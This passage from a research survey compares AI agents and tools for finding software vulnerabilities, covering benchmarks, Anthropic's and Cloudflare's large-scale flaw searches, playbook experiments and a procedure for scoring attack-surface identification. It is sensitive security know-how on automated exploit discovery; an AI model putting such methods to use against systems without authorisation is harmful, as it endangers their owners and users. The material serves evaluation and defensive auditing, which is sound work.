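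The one package that LLMVD.js lost after renaming, the utility library lodash, is a similar case. The agent had found eight possible flaws in the original. In the renamed version, it searched among about 1,046 files, kept returning to the file list and reached its limit of 54 steps without reporting anything. Someone who read only the result would see no findings and wouldn't know that the agent had run out of steps.

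A harness can also cause the analysis to miss a real flaw. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes harnesses so that a static analyser can examine warnings about driver code. One harness added a bounds check before calling the driver, which would have removed the harmful values. Another left out the first fields of a data structure, so the analysis stopped before it reached the suspect operation. The system therefore checks that the harness hasn't narrowed the input and that the analysis reaches the operation. If a harness still fails these checks after repair, the system leaves the warning unresolved.

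## Results when the agent gets a whole repository

An agent that starts with a whole repository has to choose what to read before it can trace anything. Experiments differ in how much they narrow that choice. Most specify what kind of flaw to look for or who the attacker is, and the scores are hard to interpret without knowing which of these the agent was given.

### Eleven tools on 265 known flaws

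*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest controlled comparison. (This group did not develop IRIS, the tool in which a model labels sources and sinks for CodeQL.) It tested two general coding agents, five specialised systems built on language models and four conventional analysers on 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects, with each tool tested only on the kinds of flaw it supports. The coding agents were Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Both were given the weakness class but not the flaw's location, and neither could search the internet.

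Outside data reaches a dangerous operation in four of the Java flaw classes: path traversal, command injection, code injection and cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's script in someone else's browser. These four classes contain 105 of the flaws, and their combined results are as follows.

| Tool | Flaws found, of 105 | Recall | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 82 | 78% | 275 | 30% |
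| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 60 | 57% | 117 | 51% |
| IRIS (GPT-4) | 43 | 41% | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | 33 | 31% | 443 | 7% |
| SpotBugs | 20 | 19% | 946 | 2% |
| CodeQL | 17 | 16% | 211 | 8% |
| Semgrep | 7 | 7% | 2,172 | 0.3% |

The precision figures are probably too low for every tool. Li and colleagues counted a warning as false if it involved a vulnerable file but didn't match the known flaw, even though the warning might be about another real flaw. They also ran each model-based tool only once. The agents' lead over the other tools is still too wide to be due to either problem. Their lead was smallest on command injection, where Claude Code found 5 of 11 flaws and Codex found 2.

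IRIS found ten fewer flaws with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, although it also gave 45% fewer warnings. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of result to fixed workflows, which limit what a better model can contribute. LLMDFA, which supports only two of the four classes, found 1 of 39 flaws with GPT-5.4. Nearly all its misses happened because it inferred sources and sinks from a few examples, and they didn't match the project's own functions.

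The difference in tasks could explain why these results seem to conflict with the OOPS experiment on web services, where an agent exploring freely found only 55% of the endpoints. An agent looking for path traversal can search for calls that open files and work backwards from each one, so it never needs a full list of entry points. Claude Code could therefore do well on this test with a poor map of the attack surface.

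### Where the errors came from

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects and sorted 5,896 false positives by cause. In 63% of them, the tool had misclassified a point in the program. For example, IRIS treated a call to `Map.put()` as a sink, though it only stores a value in a Java dictionary.

That figure is a poor guide to how often agents mislabel untrusted input. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,640 of the 3,734 misclassifications, and without it the share falls to 52%. The researchers gave each false positive a single cause and checked for misclassified points first, so a report with a misclassified point and other mistakes went into this category. The category also includes errors unrelated to attackers, such as believing that a pointer may be null when it can't be. Among the agents, misclassification caused 43 of Claude Code's 103 false positives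 and 3 of Codex's 9.

Another 20 of Claude Code's false positives came from not following the code far enough across functions. In one case, it reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because `create_cache` can return early without releasing what it has allocated, but its caller releases the memory when this happens. The agent overlooked a check, a release or a similar safeguard in 19 cases, and got the order of execution wrong in 15.

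Both agents missed more flaws in large files. One missed leak was in a file of more than 17,000 lines. The agents searched the text for likely allocation functions but never picked out `nlmsg_new`, which the kernel uses to allocate certain messages. File size had little effect on IRIS, because CodeQL does the tracing on a compact representation of the program.

The researchers then repeated the test on 50 memory leaks, this time giving the tools a correct list of each project's allocation and release functions. Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90%, Claude Code's from 80% to 96%, and CodeQL's from 6% to 56%. Much of the gap between CodeQL and the agents therefore came from knowledge of these functions, which a person can write down. CodeQL still missed 22 leaks, often because its queries don't handle memory that belongs to a field of a larger object.

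The experiment is only indirect evidence that a correct list of untrusted inputs would help just as much, because it concerned memory leaks, which can happen without an attacker. Whether a function allocates memory is also the same in every installation, but whether a value is untrusted can vary, because it depends on who can send it. Li and colleagues didn't test the idea directly by supplying correct sources for the 105 Java flaws. The closest evidence is the older IRIS experiment, in which GPT-4's source labels helped even with CodeQL's own sinks.

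### Warnings on current software

Results on known flaws may also be inflated because the models could have seen those flaws in training. The advisories and fixes were public, and both agents' models have a reported knowledge cutoff of August 2025. The researchers read the agents' session logs and found no sign that the agents relied on advisories or patches, but training on an advisory can lead a model to the vulnerable file without the advisory appearing in the logs.

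The current projects are a partial check. The version tested is newer than the cutoff in 21 of the 24, though much of the code may be older. The table covers the 12 Java projects in which the tools looked for the four input-driven classes.

| Tool | Warnings | Judged false | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| CodeQL | 91 | 70 | 77% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | 268 | 211 | 79% |
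| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 56 | 50 | 89% |

Across all 24 projects, 20% of Codex's warnings and 79% of Claude Code's were false. Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 21, so Codex seems to have checked more before reporting. But Codex also judged which warnings, including its own, were real. The researchers checked 621 of its judgements by hand and found 94% correct. That is reassuring for the study as a whole but doesn't rule out a bias towards its own warnings. With only 16 Codex warnings in the table, the 95% interval for its false discovery rate runs from 18% to 61%.

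Codex had a lower rate but also few findings. It gave 10 warnings that it later judged real, while IRIS gave 57, all for path traversal. Some of the 57 may be different code paths to the same flaw. Nobody knows how many flaws these projects contain, so the table can't show how many each tool missed.

### Tests with newer models or less help

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2026 on 250 tasks. It is unrelated to CWE-Bench-Java, the IRIS benchmark. The tasks used real open-source projects with newly added flaws, so there was no advisory or published fix a model could have memorized. The agent received the repository and a description of the system and its threat model, but not the weakness class, location or number of flaws. It had one hour to find and repair them. An attempt passed only if the prepared attacks then failed and the program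 still worked normally.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67% of single attempts. Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were within three percentage points of it, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 58% at four cents an attempt. These coding agents had no security scaffold. Their results are good evidence that an agent can find and fix a flaw in an unfamiliar project in one session once the attacker is known.

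Repeated attempts helped Opus 5.5 less than its average pass rate of 67% suggests. If it had a 67% chance on every task, it would pass at least one of four attempts on 99% of them. It did so on 79%, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon solved 28 of the tasks that Opus 5.5 failed, raising the total from 198 to 226 of the 250 tasks.

"Trust boundaries and request handling" was the hardest of the ten groups of flaws. The best agents passed 58% of attempts there, and the average agent passed 45%. Authentication and login sessions were almost as hard, while the best agent passed about 80% of attempts on cryptography and secrets. The low scores on trust boundaries may mean that agents have trouble recognising untrusted input, but an agent could also fail by finding the flaw and repairing it badly. Planted flaws may also be easier to notice than flaws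 that have survived years of review.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested finding flaws separately from fixing them and reported much lower scores. For each of 500 real flaws from 290 repositories, 27 models received a general description of the weakness class and had to name the vulnerable files. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.229. For 38.4% of the tasks, no model located the flaw. Scores were lower in larger repositories.

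Different test conditions explain part of the gap from Claude Code's 78% recall. Priyanshu and colleagues allowed 15 read-only commands per task, while on current projects in the earlier comparison Claude Code averaged about 113 tool calls and Codex about 59. Scoring was also stricter. A file counted as vulnerable if the eventual fix changed it, and fixes changed a median of three files. An agent that named one of three vulnerable files and no others would score 0.5. The benchmark is a fair test of a quick first search, but it probably understates what an agent could find with more time.

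All of these tests score an agent against known flaws. *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that this makes recall a biased measure, because an agent gets no credit for finding a different, genuine flaw. The bias is worst when the agent has a whole repository and isn't given a weakness class to look for, since it has the most other flaws to find. Field searches avoid this problem but have no list of the flaws the agent missed.

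### How Mythos Preview chose its files

The model had less direction in the search for unknown flaws that Anthropic described in April 2026 than in most of the controlled tests. Carlini and colleagues put a project and its source code in a container without internet access, started Claude Code with Mythos Preview, and used a one-paragraph prompt to ask it to find a vulnerability. The agent could read the code, run the program and use a debugger. The researchers chose the projects, and the flaws they describe are mainly memory errors.

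Each agent got a different file to focus on, mainly so that the agents wouldn't all find the same bug. They started with the files the model had ranked highest on the 1-to-5 scale mentioned earlier, then worked down. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that parses raw internet data or handles user authentication would get a 5.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old mistake in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, which let a remote attacker crash the machine. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found flaws including a 16-year-old error in a video decoder. In both cases, the faulty code handles data that strangers can supply. A good ranking would produce this result, but a search of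 the same code without a ranking might also have found the flaws.

The run that found the TCP flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. The model's ranking of the files affects how many unsuccessful runs come first. Suppose a project has 10,000 files and a run costs $20, so that one run per file would cost $200,000. If the vulnerable file is among the top 1,000, the search reaches it for at most $20,000. If the model ranks it lower, a team with $20,000 never examines it.

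No published test removes the ranking step, so its contribution is unknown. The step requires the model to judge roughly where outside data arrives, though the researchers decided that files should be ranked and what the top and bottom scores should mean. A score for each file is much coarser than a list of entry points. The ranking can miss an ordinary-looking helper function that receives an attacker's data from several files away, although an agent working on another file may still follow the data to that function.

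The same publication also reports a test separate from this search. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity tiers and took full control of ten programs. Claude Opus 4.6 caused a few hundred crashes, only one of them above the second tier. The entry points were given as part of the test, so the results don't show whether the models could have chosen them on their own.

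The later disclosure figures confirm that the search works on a large scale. Anthropic reports that by 2 November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, including some without outside review, and knew of 629 patches. It considers patches a more reliable sign of impact than confirmed findings, but the patch count will lag for some time, so 629 is a minimum.

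### Cloudflare divides the search

In *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), Grant Bourzikas describes how Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, started by pointing an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asking for vulnerabilities, without dividing up the work. The agent produced findings but didn't cover the code well. It pursued one idea at a time, and as its context filled up, the software that condensed its earlier work could discard useful results. Bourzikas estimates that one session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the surface.

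That number is an experienced user's estimate, and Bourzikas doesn't explain how anyone would measure it. It also seems hard to reconcile with the controlled comparison, in which Claude Code found 82 of the 105 Java flaws. An agent that examined a random tenth of a percent of each project would most likely have found none. The weakness class probably explains much of the difference, because an agent looking only for path traversal can ignore most of the program, while one asked to find any vulnerability has no reason to skip any of it. Memory of published flaws may also have helped Claude Code.

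Cloudflare found that a narrow request worked much better. Its example request names one kind of flaw, one function and the trust boundary above that function. It also describes the system and lists what earlier agents covered. Writing thousands of such requests by hand is impractical, so Cloudflare built a scaffold to produce them and used it on more than fifty of its own repositories.

1. In the Recon stage, an agent reads the repository from the top and assigns a subagent to each subsystem. It writes a document listing trust boundaries, entry points and the likely attack surface, and creates the first search tasks.
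2. About fifty Hunt agents work at once, each looking for one type of attack in a limited area. They can compile and run code to test their ideas.
3. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and can't add findings of its own.
4. In the Gapfill stage, areas that the hunters touched but didn't examine thoroughly go back into the queue.
5. After merging duplicates, the scaffold runs a Trace stage for confirmed flaws in shared libraries. One agent per dependent repository checks whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside.
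6. Successful traces become new search tasks in the repositories that expose the flaw, and a final agent writes the reports.

The Trace stage addresses the problem seen with Node.js packages, where a library mishandled hostile arguments but only some applications passed it such arguments. Bourzikas considers Trace the most important stage. Separating it from the hunt also helped because the model did better when asked separately whether code is faulty and whether an attacker can reach it.

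Other leading models run in this scaffold found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they often stopped before working out whether anyone could exploit them. Cloudflare gives no counts for this comparison or for the original agent. Its account helps explain why a bare request fails on a large codebase, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from Recon and how much from running many more agents.

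### A better procedure or a stronger model

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of procedure in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*. They kept the model and its tools fixed and changed only a written guide, or playbook, which started empty. One agent audited projects with known flaws, a second compared its reports with the advisories, and a third revised the playbook. This process used 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025. They then froze the playbook and tested it on 371 serious flaws published between January and April 2026, without showing the agents the advisories.

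The table shows how many of the 371 flaws each agent found. The smaller Qwen models used playbooks developed by the other two, with a short supplement adapting them to the new model.

| Model | No playbook | GPT-5.4's playbook | GLM-5.1's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 23 | Not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | Not tested | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 7 | 17 |

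GPT-5.4 improved by more than chance would explain, and so did both Qwen models with GLM-5.1's playbook. GLM-5.1's own gain of six flaws could easily be luck. With the right playbook, either Qwen model found more of the flaws than GPT-5.4 did without one. But GLM-5.1 without any playbook still beat GPT-5.4 with its own, so the procedure didn't cancel out the differences between models. (The two ran in different scaffolds, which may explain some of that gap.)

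These scores are far below Codex's 57% on the Java flaws, although both experiments used GPT-5.4 in Codex. Wang and colleagues withheld the weakness class and chose flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff. They also required a finding to match one particular advisory in a project that might contain many flaws. The two studies don't show how much each of these differences lowered the scores.

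The strict matching misses some of the playbook's benefit. Human reviewers checked samples of the serious findings that matched no advisory. For GPT-5.4, 29% of the sampled findings were false without the playbook, and none were false with it. If those samples are typical, GPT-5.4 reported about 26 real flaws without the playbook and 120 with it. By the same rough method, GLM-5.1 went from about 150 real flaws to about 250, even though its number of advisory matches hardly changed. Each sample had only 17 to 29 findings, so these totals could be far off.

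The two playbooks differ on how to choose what to read. GPT-5.4's version starts with entry points and trust boundaries, keeps three to six groups of components under consideration and requires evidence before ruling one out. GLM-5.1's version goes through the types of flaw in order and includes eight instructions to continue after finding something. Those repeated instructions address the same early stopping that spoiled the endpoint lists in the OOPS experiment, and they helped the weaker models most. Directing attention also had a drawback, because in 2% to 7% of cases an agent found the target without a playbook but missed it with one.

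Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, report a similar advantage for flaws in a program's access rules. For example, in libvirt, which manages virtual machines, a function that changes a timeout should have refused clients with read-only access, but it lacked the check that similar functions have. To spot the flaw, a reviewer has to know that the program treats read-only clients as less trusted, because nothing inside the function looks wrong and no suspicious value reaches a sink.

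Antaeus removes functions that show no sign of security relevance, then has a model rank the rest by their signatures and the functions they call. For each high-ranking function, another prompt supplies the nearby code and a summary of the program's trust boundaries. With Claude Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 20 of 35 known flaws in C and C++ projects, substantially more than the newer Opus 4.8 found as an unaided agent at a similar cost. With GPT-5.4, it found 14. Its developers designed the ranking for the two classes of flaw in the test, so some of the advantage comes from knowing what to look for.

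A fixed procedure can also make a good model worse. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Codex found 66 of 110 memory errors in C and C++, while RepoAudit, a specialised system using the same model, GPT-5.4, found 2. RepoAudit comes with a short list of memory functions and requires the model to describe paths in a set format, but the next program often can't read those descriptions. Even with the correct list of functions, RepoAudit found 24 of the 50 leaks, compared with 45 for Codex. Cloudflare's scaffold is much less restrictive, because it divides up the code and the questions but lets each agent explore its own area freely.

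### Who draws the map

A single open-ended agent session covers a large codebase badly, as Cloudflare found, and ranking the files or following a systematic procedure helps. But models did much of that work themselves. Mythos Preview ranked the files, Cloudflare's Recon agents list the trust boundaries and entry points, and the agents in the playbook experiment wrote their own procedures from scratch.

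People decided that the work should be split, defined the stages and supplied examples of important files. The playbooks also depended on 813 known answers, which no one has for a new project. Cloudflare's engineers were scanning their own systems, so they were well placed to notice if the Recon document left out a major service. Someone auditing an unfamiliar program couldn't spot such an omission so easily.

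Newer models may need less scaffolding. The four best agents in *CWE-bench* passed about two-thirds of their attempts, each in a single session with only the system's description and threat model supplied. That makes an elaborate scaffold hard to justify for a modest project with a clear description of its attacker. A scaffold may still be worthwhile for something like an operating system, where the goal is to find as many flaws as possible and an agent can read only a small part of the code in a one-hour session.

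The evidence that agents can map trust boundaries and attacker-reachable inputs is also weaker than the evidence that such a map helps. Anthropic and Cloudflare report bugs, but a search can find many real bugs and still miss an entire route into the program. Cloudflare's Gapfill stage might not catch this, because it requeues areas that hunters have already touched. If Recon misses a network listener, the code behind it gets no search task unless a hunter happens to reach it or a trace from a shared library leads there.

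## Measuring input identification separately from bug finding

The number of bugs an agent finds doesn't measure how much of the attack surface it identified. An agent can find many real bugs and still miss a whole route into the program, or it can list every entry point and then overlook most of the flaws behind them. An evaluator therefore has to score each step toward a finding separately.

### Four steps in one score

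Take one flaw that an attacker can reach. Let L mean that the agent lists an entry point leading to the flaw, E that it examines the faulty code, N that it notices the flaw, and R that it shows an attacker can reach it. The chance of overall success is then a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(success) = P(L) × P(E | L) × P(N | L, E) × P(R | L, E, N)

Suppose an agent lists the right entry point for 80% of flaws, examines the faulty code in half of those cases, notices 30% of the flaws it examines and shows reachability for 90% of those. It succeeds on 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108 of the flaws, or about 11%. If a person hands over the right code and its entry point, the first two factors become 1 and the success rate rises to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. (In practice the third factor may rise as well, because handing someone a function hints that something is wrong with it.)

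An agent can also start at a dangerous operation and work backwards without listing entry points first. To credit flaws found this way, an evaluator should add a second term, P(not L) × P(success | not L). If the agent finds 5% of the flaws whose entry points it didn't list, the term adds 0.2 × 0.05, or one percentage point.

Two agents can have the same total and very different strengths.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
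|---|---|---|
| Entry point listed | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Code examined, given that | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Flaw noticed, given that | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reachability shown, given that | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Overall success | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Success with a complete list of entry points | 0.135 | 0.36 |
| Success with the right code handed over | 0.27 | 0.40 |

A complete list of entry points would add less than 3 points to A's score and about 25 to B's. A company that already knows its attack surface should therefore choose B, even though the two would rank equally on a benchmark that reports only overall success.

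In *SWE-Test*, a model must write an input that makes a C or C++ program take a particular branch. The scoring separates reaching the right function from satisfying the branch's condition. With feedback on their attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3 each passed 21 of 60 tasks. But they reached the right function in 48, 41 and 31 tasks respectively, so their success rates after reaching it were 44%, 51% and 68%. Because the tasks name the target branch, they measure how well a model can reach a known location, but not whether it would have chosen to look there.

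### Starting from a harness in the AI Cyber Challenge

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws automatically, supplied the fuzz harnesses. Team Atlanta's *From Harness to Vulnerability* explains how a group of agents in Atlantis, the winning system, worked outwards from a harness.

1. The first agent, CPUA, reads the harness and lists the functions that handle its input. It gives each function a priority and marks the parameters that carry untrusted data.
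2. CGPA finds the full definition of each function, using text search, a code index and Joern. If several definitions match, a model can choose between them.
3. MCGA follows the calls from each function to the next, up to a depth limit, and asks a model to mark dangerous operations along the way.
4. BCDA judges whether a marked operation is a real flaw and works out what conditions would trigger it.
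5. BGA writes small programs that generate test inputs, which also go to a fuzzer.

The last two agents start only if MCGA marks a sink, so a missed label in the third step ends the search. Team Atlanta's *MLLA* describes a success in Apache Tika, a library that extracts text from documents. Tika had just gained a parser for a 3D model format that uses a ZIP archive containing a manifest, which names an XML file. An input had to pass the archive and manifest checks before it reached the flaw in the XML handling. Tracing this path was difficult, but the organisers had already picked the entry point.

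CPUA identifies untrusted inputs within the harness, but Team Atlanta acknowledges that CPUA can't find an important function that the harness doesn't expose, and gives nginx as an example. In the formula, the harness set P(L) to 1 for one entry point and left the rest of the attack surface out of the test.

Atlantis found six previously unknown flaws in the competition, along with others, and the agents described above contributed to at least seven of the total. Team Atlanta couldn't measure the agents' exact contribution because it had turned off detailed logging to save money. An evaluator needs those logs to score each step.

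### What the benchmarks supply

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects in OSS-Fuzz. In the main task, level 1, the agent gets the source code, a program to attack and a description of the flaw that often includes its type and approximate location. It must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. Level 0 omits the description, level 2 adds the stack trace from the crash, and level 3 adds the fix.

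*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic of the four levels because it resembles the work of a developer starting from a bug report. That is true of reproducing a reported bug, but someone auditing new code has no report, so their task is closer to level 0. GPT-4.1, now a very old model, succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. Even at level 0, the supplied program determines where the input enters.

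*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to finding and repairing 920 flaws. The paper describes its "end-to-end" setting as supplying only the code and its build environment, but the prompt also tells the agent to find the fuzz harness, trace from it into the library and look for memory errors, including several listed types. GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but its repair also stopped the intended flaw in only 22.2% of tasks. Both figures are useful measures of finding flaws behind a known entry point.

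*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and it provides no harness. In its "Detect" task, the agent gets the code, running servers and, where relevant, user logins. Easier versions add the weakness class, then the title of the original report, then its full details. The best agent succeeded on 12.5% of Detect tasks in up to three attempts, compared with 67.5% for the best agent on tasks that described the flaw. These agents used models from early 2025.

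The logins themselves are a hint about what to test. In one task, any user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, could delete another user's project. An agent given accounts for two users has good reason to check whether one can interfere with the other.

Hints can also be hard to notice in a published comparison. Shakevsky and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code as reference points for Antiproof, using a prompt that named the file to search for flaws. They published the full prompt, but a reader who saw only the scores could easily assume the agents had searched the whole repository.

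Two newer tests include the entry point as part of the answer. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records the route from entry point to flaw for 184 published advisories. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for 72 flaws in software for building AI agents. The table compares what these and other tests supply.

| Test | Description of the flaw | Entry point | File | Bug class |
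|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym*, level 0 | No | Fixed by the supplied program | No | Implied by the crash test |
| *CyberGym*, level 1 | Yes | Fixed by the supplied program | Often approximate | Usually |
| *CyberGym-E2E*, end-to-end | No | Fuzz harness | No | Memory errors |
| OSS-Fuzz test by Carlini and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Implied by the crash test |
| *BountyBench*, Detect | No | Running servers and logins | No | Only at easier levels |
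| Agent runs by Shakevsky and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| File search by Priyanshu and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| *VulnGym*, main task | Yes | Only if the advisory names it | Only if the advisory names it | Usually |
| *AgentXploit*, end-to-end | No | The interface open to the attacker | No | No |
| CWE-bench | No, but a threat model | No | No | No |
| Playbook test by Wang and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

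A test can have "No" in every column and still not measure input identification. In the playbook test, an agent that listed the whole attack surface but missed the flaw scored the same as one that never found the right component.

### Tests that score entry points

The OOPS experiment comes closest to scoring a complete list of inputs. In it, a freely exploring agent found only 55% of the endpoints that experts had listed. But the experiment covered only web endpoints and didn't examine which attackers could use each one.

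VulnGym covers fewer routes in each project but records more about them. Each of its 408 routes has an entry point, a critical operation where the flaw takes effect, and the steps between them. Two reviewers checked every route independently and agreed well (kappa 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one task, the agent gets the critical operation and must name the entry points that lead to it. In another, it gets the entry point and must find the critical operation. An answer counts as correct if it is in the right file and within five lines of the recorded location.

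In the main task, the agent gets the advisory's title and description and must supply the whole route. The best of nine combinations of model and scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenHands, matched a route for seven of the 31 advisories with the longest routes. Those advisories have 46 recorded routes in total, and it matched only seven, so it never matched two routes to the same flaw. Neither did any other combination. The flaws they found may have had only one recorded route each, but the agents may also have stopped once they had a plausible answer. A developer who relies on that answer could add a check at one entry point and leave another open. Ji and colleagues didn't include the strongest models in this comparison, and the agents could only read files, so newer agents with more tools might do much better.

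Liang and colleagues test agents in separate modes. In the analysis-only mode, the agent runs nothing and gets credit only if it names the right sensitive operation and a compatible input that the attacker controls. In the exploit-only mode, it gets a description of the flaw and the operation. The end-to-end mode withholds these details, and an attack counts only if it goes through the interface open to the attacker. In this mode, the AgentXploit system succeeded on 59.3% of the 72 flaws and Codex on 38.4%, using the same model. Codex reached 46.3% when given the same token budget as AgentXploit, so more than a third of the gap came from AgentXploit's extra computation.

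Both tests start from known flaws, so neither can show whether an agent found the entry points that lead only to safe code or to flaws nobody has reported. Threat models are even harder to score. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that generates threats and attack trees, which a panel of language-model raters scores. A judge from a different model family gave ratings within one level of the panel's 97.6% of the time. This shows that the ratings are consistent, but all the models could overlook the same trust boundary, and human experts had not yet checked the results. No published test appears to score an agent's threat model against one that experts wrote independently.

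### A procedure for an evaluator

An evaluator can build such a test from existing methods. The table lists the steps and the problems that common shortcuts cause.

| Step | Shortcut | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down one attacker model for all agents | Leave the attacker open | Agents gain or lose credit through disagreements about who the attacker is |
| 2. Build a reference list from independent experts and runtime traces | Use one tool's list | An agent with the same blind spots as the tool looks complete |
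| 3. Score the agent's list before it looks for flaws, by kind of entry point | Report one average | Common kinds hide the absence of rare ones |
| 4. Run the same flaws at every assistance level | Use different flaws at each level | Easier flaws look like the effect of more help |
| 5. Include decoys that the attacker can't reach | Include only real flaws | An agent that calls everything reachable gets full marks |
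| 6. Use code newer than the training data | Use well-known projects | Memory looks like analysis |
| 7. Record every human hint | Call the run autonomous | The agent gets credit for human choices |

The playbook test by Wang and colleagues defines its attacker partly through CVSS, as someone with few or no privileges who attacks over the network or locally, without special conditions. Even so, maintainers regarded some reported problems as features meant for trusted users. To test whether an agent can also work out the attacker model for itself, the evaluator should have it submit one first, score it, and then replace it with the predefined one so that an early mistake doesn't spoil every later score.

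At least two experts should independently list the entry points to build the reference list. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many entry points both missed. If one expert lists 40, the other lists 36, and 32 are on both lists, the lists contain 44 distinct entry points. The standard capture-recapture estimate of the true total is 40 × 36 / 32 = 45, which suggests that both experts missed one. This estimate is usually too low because experts tend to overlook the same obscure inputs.

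Runtime traces help find inputs that experts missed. The evaluator runs the program under its tests and in normal use, and logs each function that first receives data from a connection, a file or another program. The traces miss code that never ran, so they should supplement the experts' list rather than replace it. The experts then decide which of the added functions the chosen attacker can use.

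Suppose a program has 40 web routes and 3 local sockets, and an agent asked to list its entry points finds all the routes but none of the sockets. Its overall recall is 93%, but its recall for sockets is zero. Precision should depend on the attacker. If the attacker is a remote stranger, a command that only administrators can send should count as a false positive, even though it is a real entry point. Scores for rare kinds of entry point are uncertain because there are few examples. An agent that finds 8 of 10 sockets has a recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 94%.

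Each flaw should appear in at least three separate sessions with different levels of assistance: one with the repository alone, one with the repository and the correct list of entry points, and one with the faulty code and its entry point. The ratios between the success rates estimate the first two factors. For agent A, 0.108 / 0.135 recovers the first factor, 0.8, and 0.135 / 0.27 recovers the second, 0.5. Existing experiments cover parts of this range. o3 found the known ksmbd bug in 8 of 100 runs when given the right handler, but in only 1 of 100 when given every handler. Li and colleagues raised agents' recall on memory leaks by supplying a list of allocation functions.

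The evaluator also has to check which flaw the agent found. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines cases in which an accepted crash may come from a flaw other than the one in the task. The opposite error occurred in the playbook test, where a run counted as a miss although it had found a flaw that a later advisory confirmed. Recording "intended flaw" and "other real flaw" separately avoids both errors.

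Useful decoys, meaning flaws that an attacker can't reach, include a faulty function that nothing calls, an unsafe command that uses only root's configuration file, and a decoder for a format that is switched off. The program should also contain a matching flaw for each decoy, with the same mistake in a place the attacker can reach. An agent that reports every flaw would then have a precision of only 50%. *RealVuln* (2026) similarly includes 120 false-positive traps alongside 676 real flaws. Its 26 deliberately vulnerable applications total only about 20,000 lines, so it tests an agent's judgement more than its ability to search. It also counts a missing login as a flaw even where a teaching application omits the login on purpose, so what counts as a flaw depends heavily on the assumed deployment.

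Tests of input identification should use code that is new or private. Choosing flaws published after a model's training data ends, as many benchmarks do, is not enough, because the model may have read the project's manual and years of discussion about its architecture. For example, it could list nginx's entry points from memory even if the flaw behind one of them were new.

Comparing a model's success on older and newer flaws can miss an effect of memory from training. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of flaws from before its knowledge cutoff and 5.6% of the 142 from after it. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but there were too few newer flaws to tell whether memory explains much of the difference or none of it.

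The evaluator should also remove the project's version history, which may contain the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that PatchAgent, a repair system, deletes the history from the copy it patches but leaves it in the copy that the agent's file viewer reads.

The record of human hints should include the full prompt, any folders someone excluded, the logins and test data supplied, and every restart and discarded run. It should also state the budget, which can affect results as much as a hint. In CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 found and repaired a flaw in 37.9% of tasks with a $10 limit and in 62.6% without one.

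### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose one agent's true success rate is 40% and another's is 60%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the 5% significance level, which takes about 97 flaws per agent if each gets a different random set. Fewer are needed if both agents get the same flaws, because only the flaws on which their results differ affect the comparison. If their results differ on 40% of the flaws, 77 flaws are enough, and if they differ on 30%, 57 are enough. Detecting a 10-point gap with separate sets takes about 390 flaws per agent.

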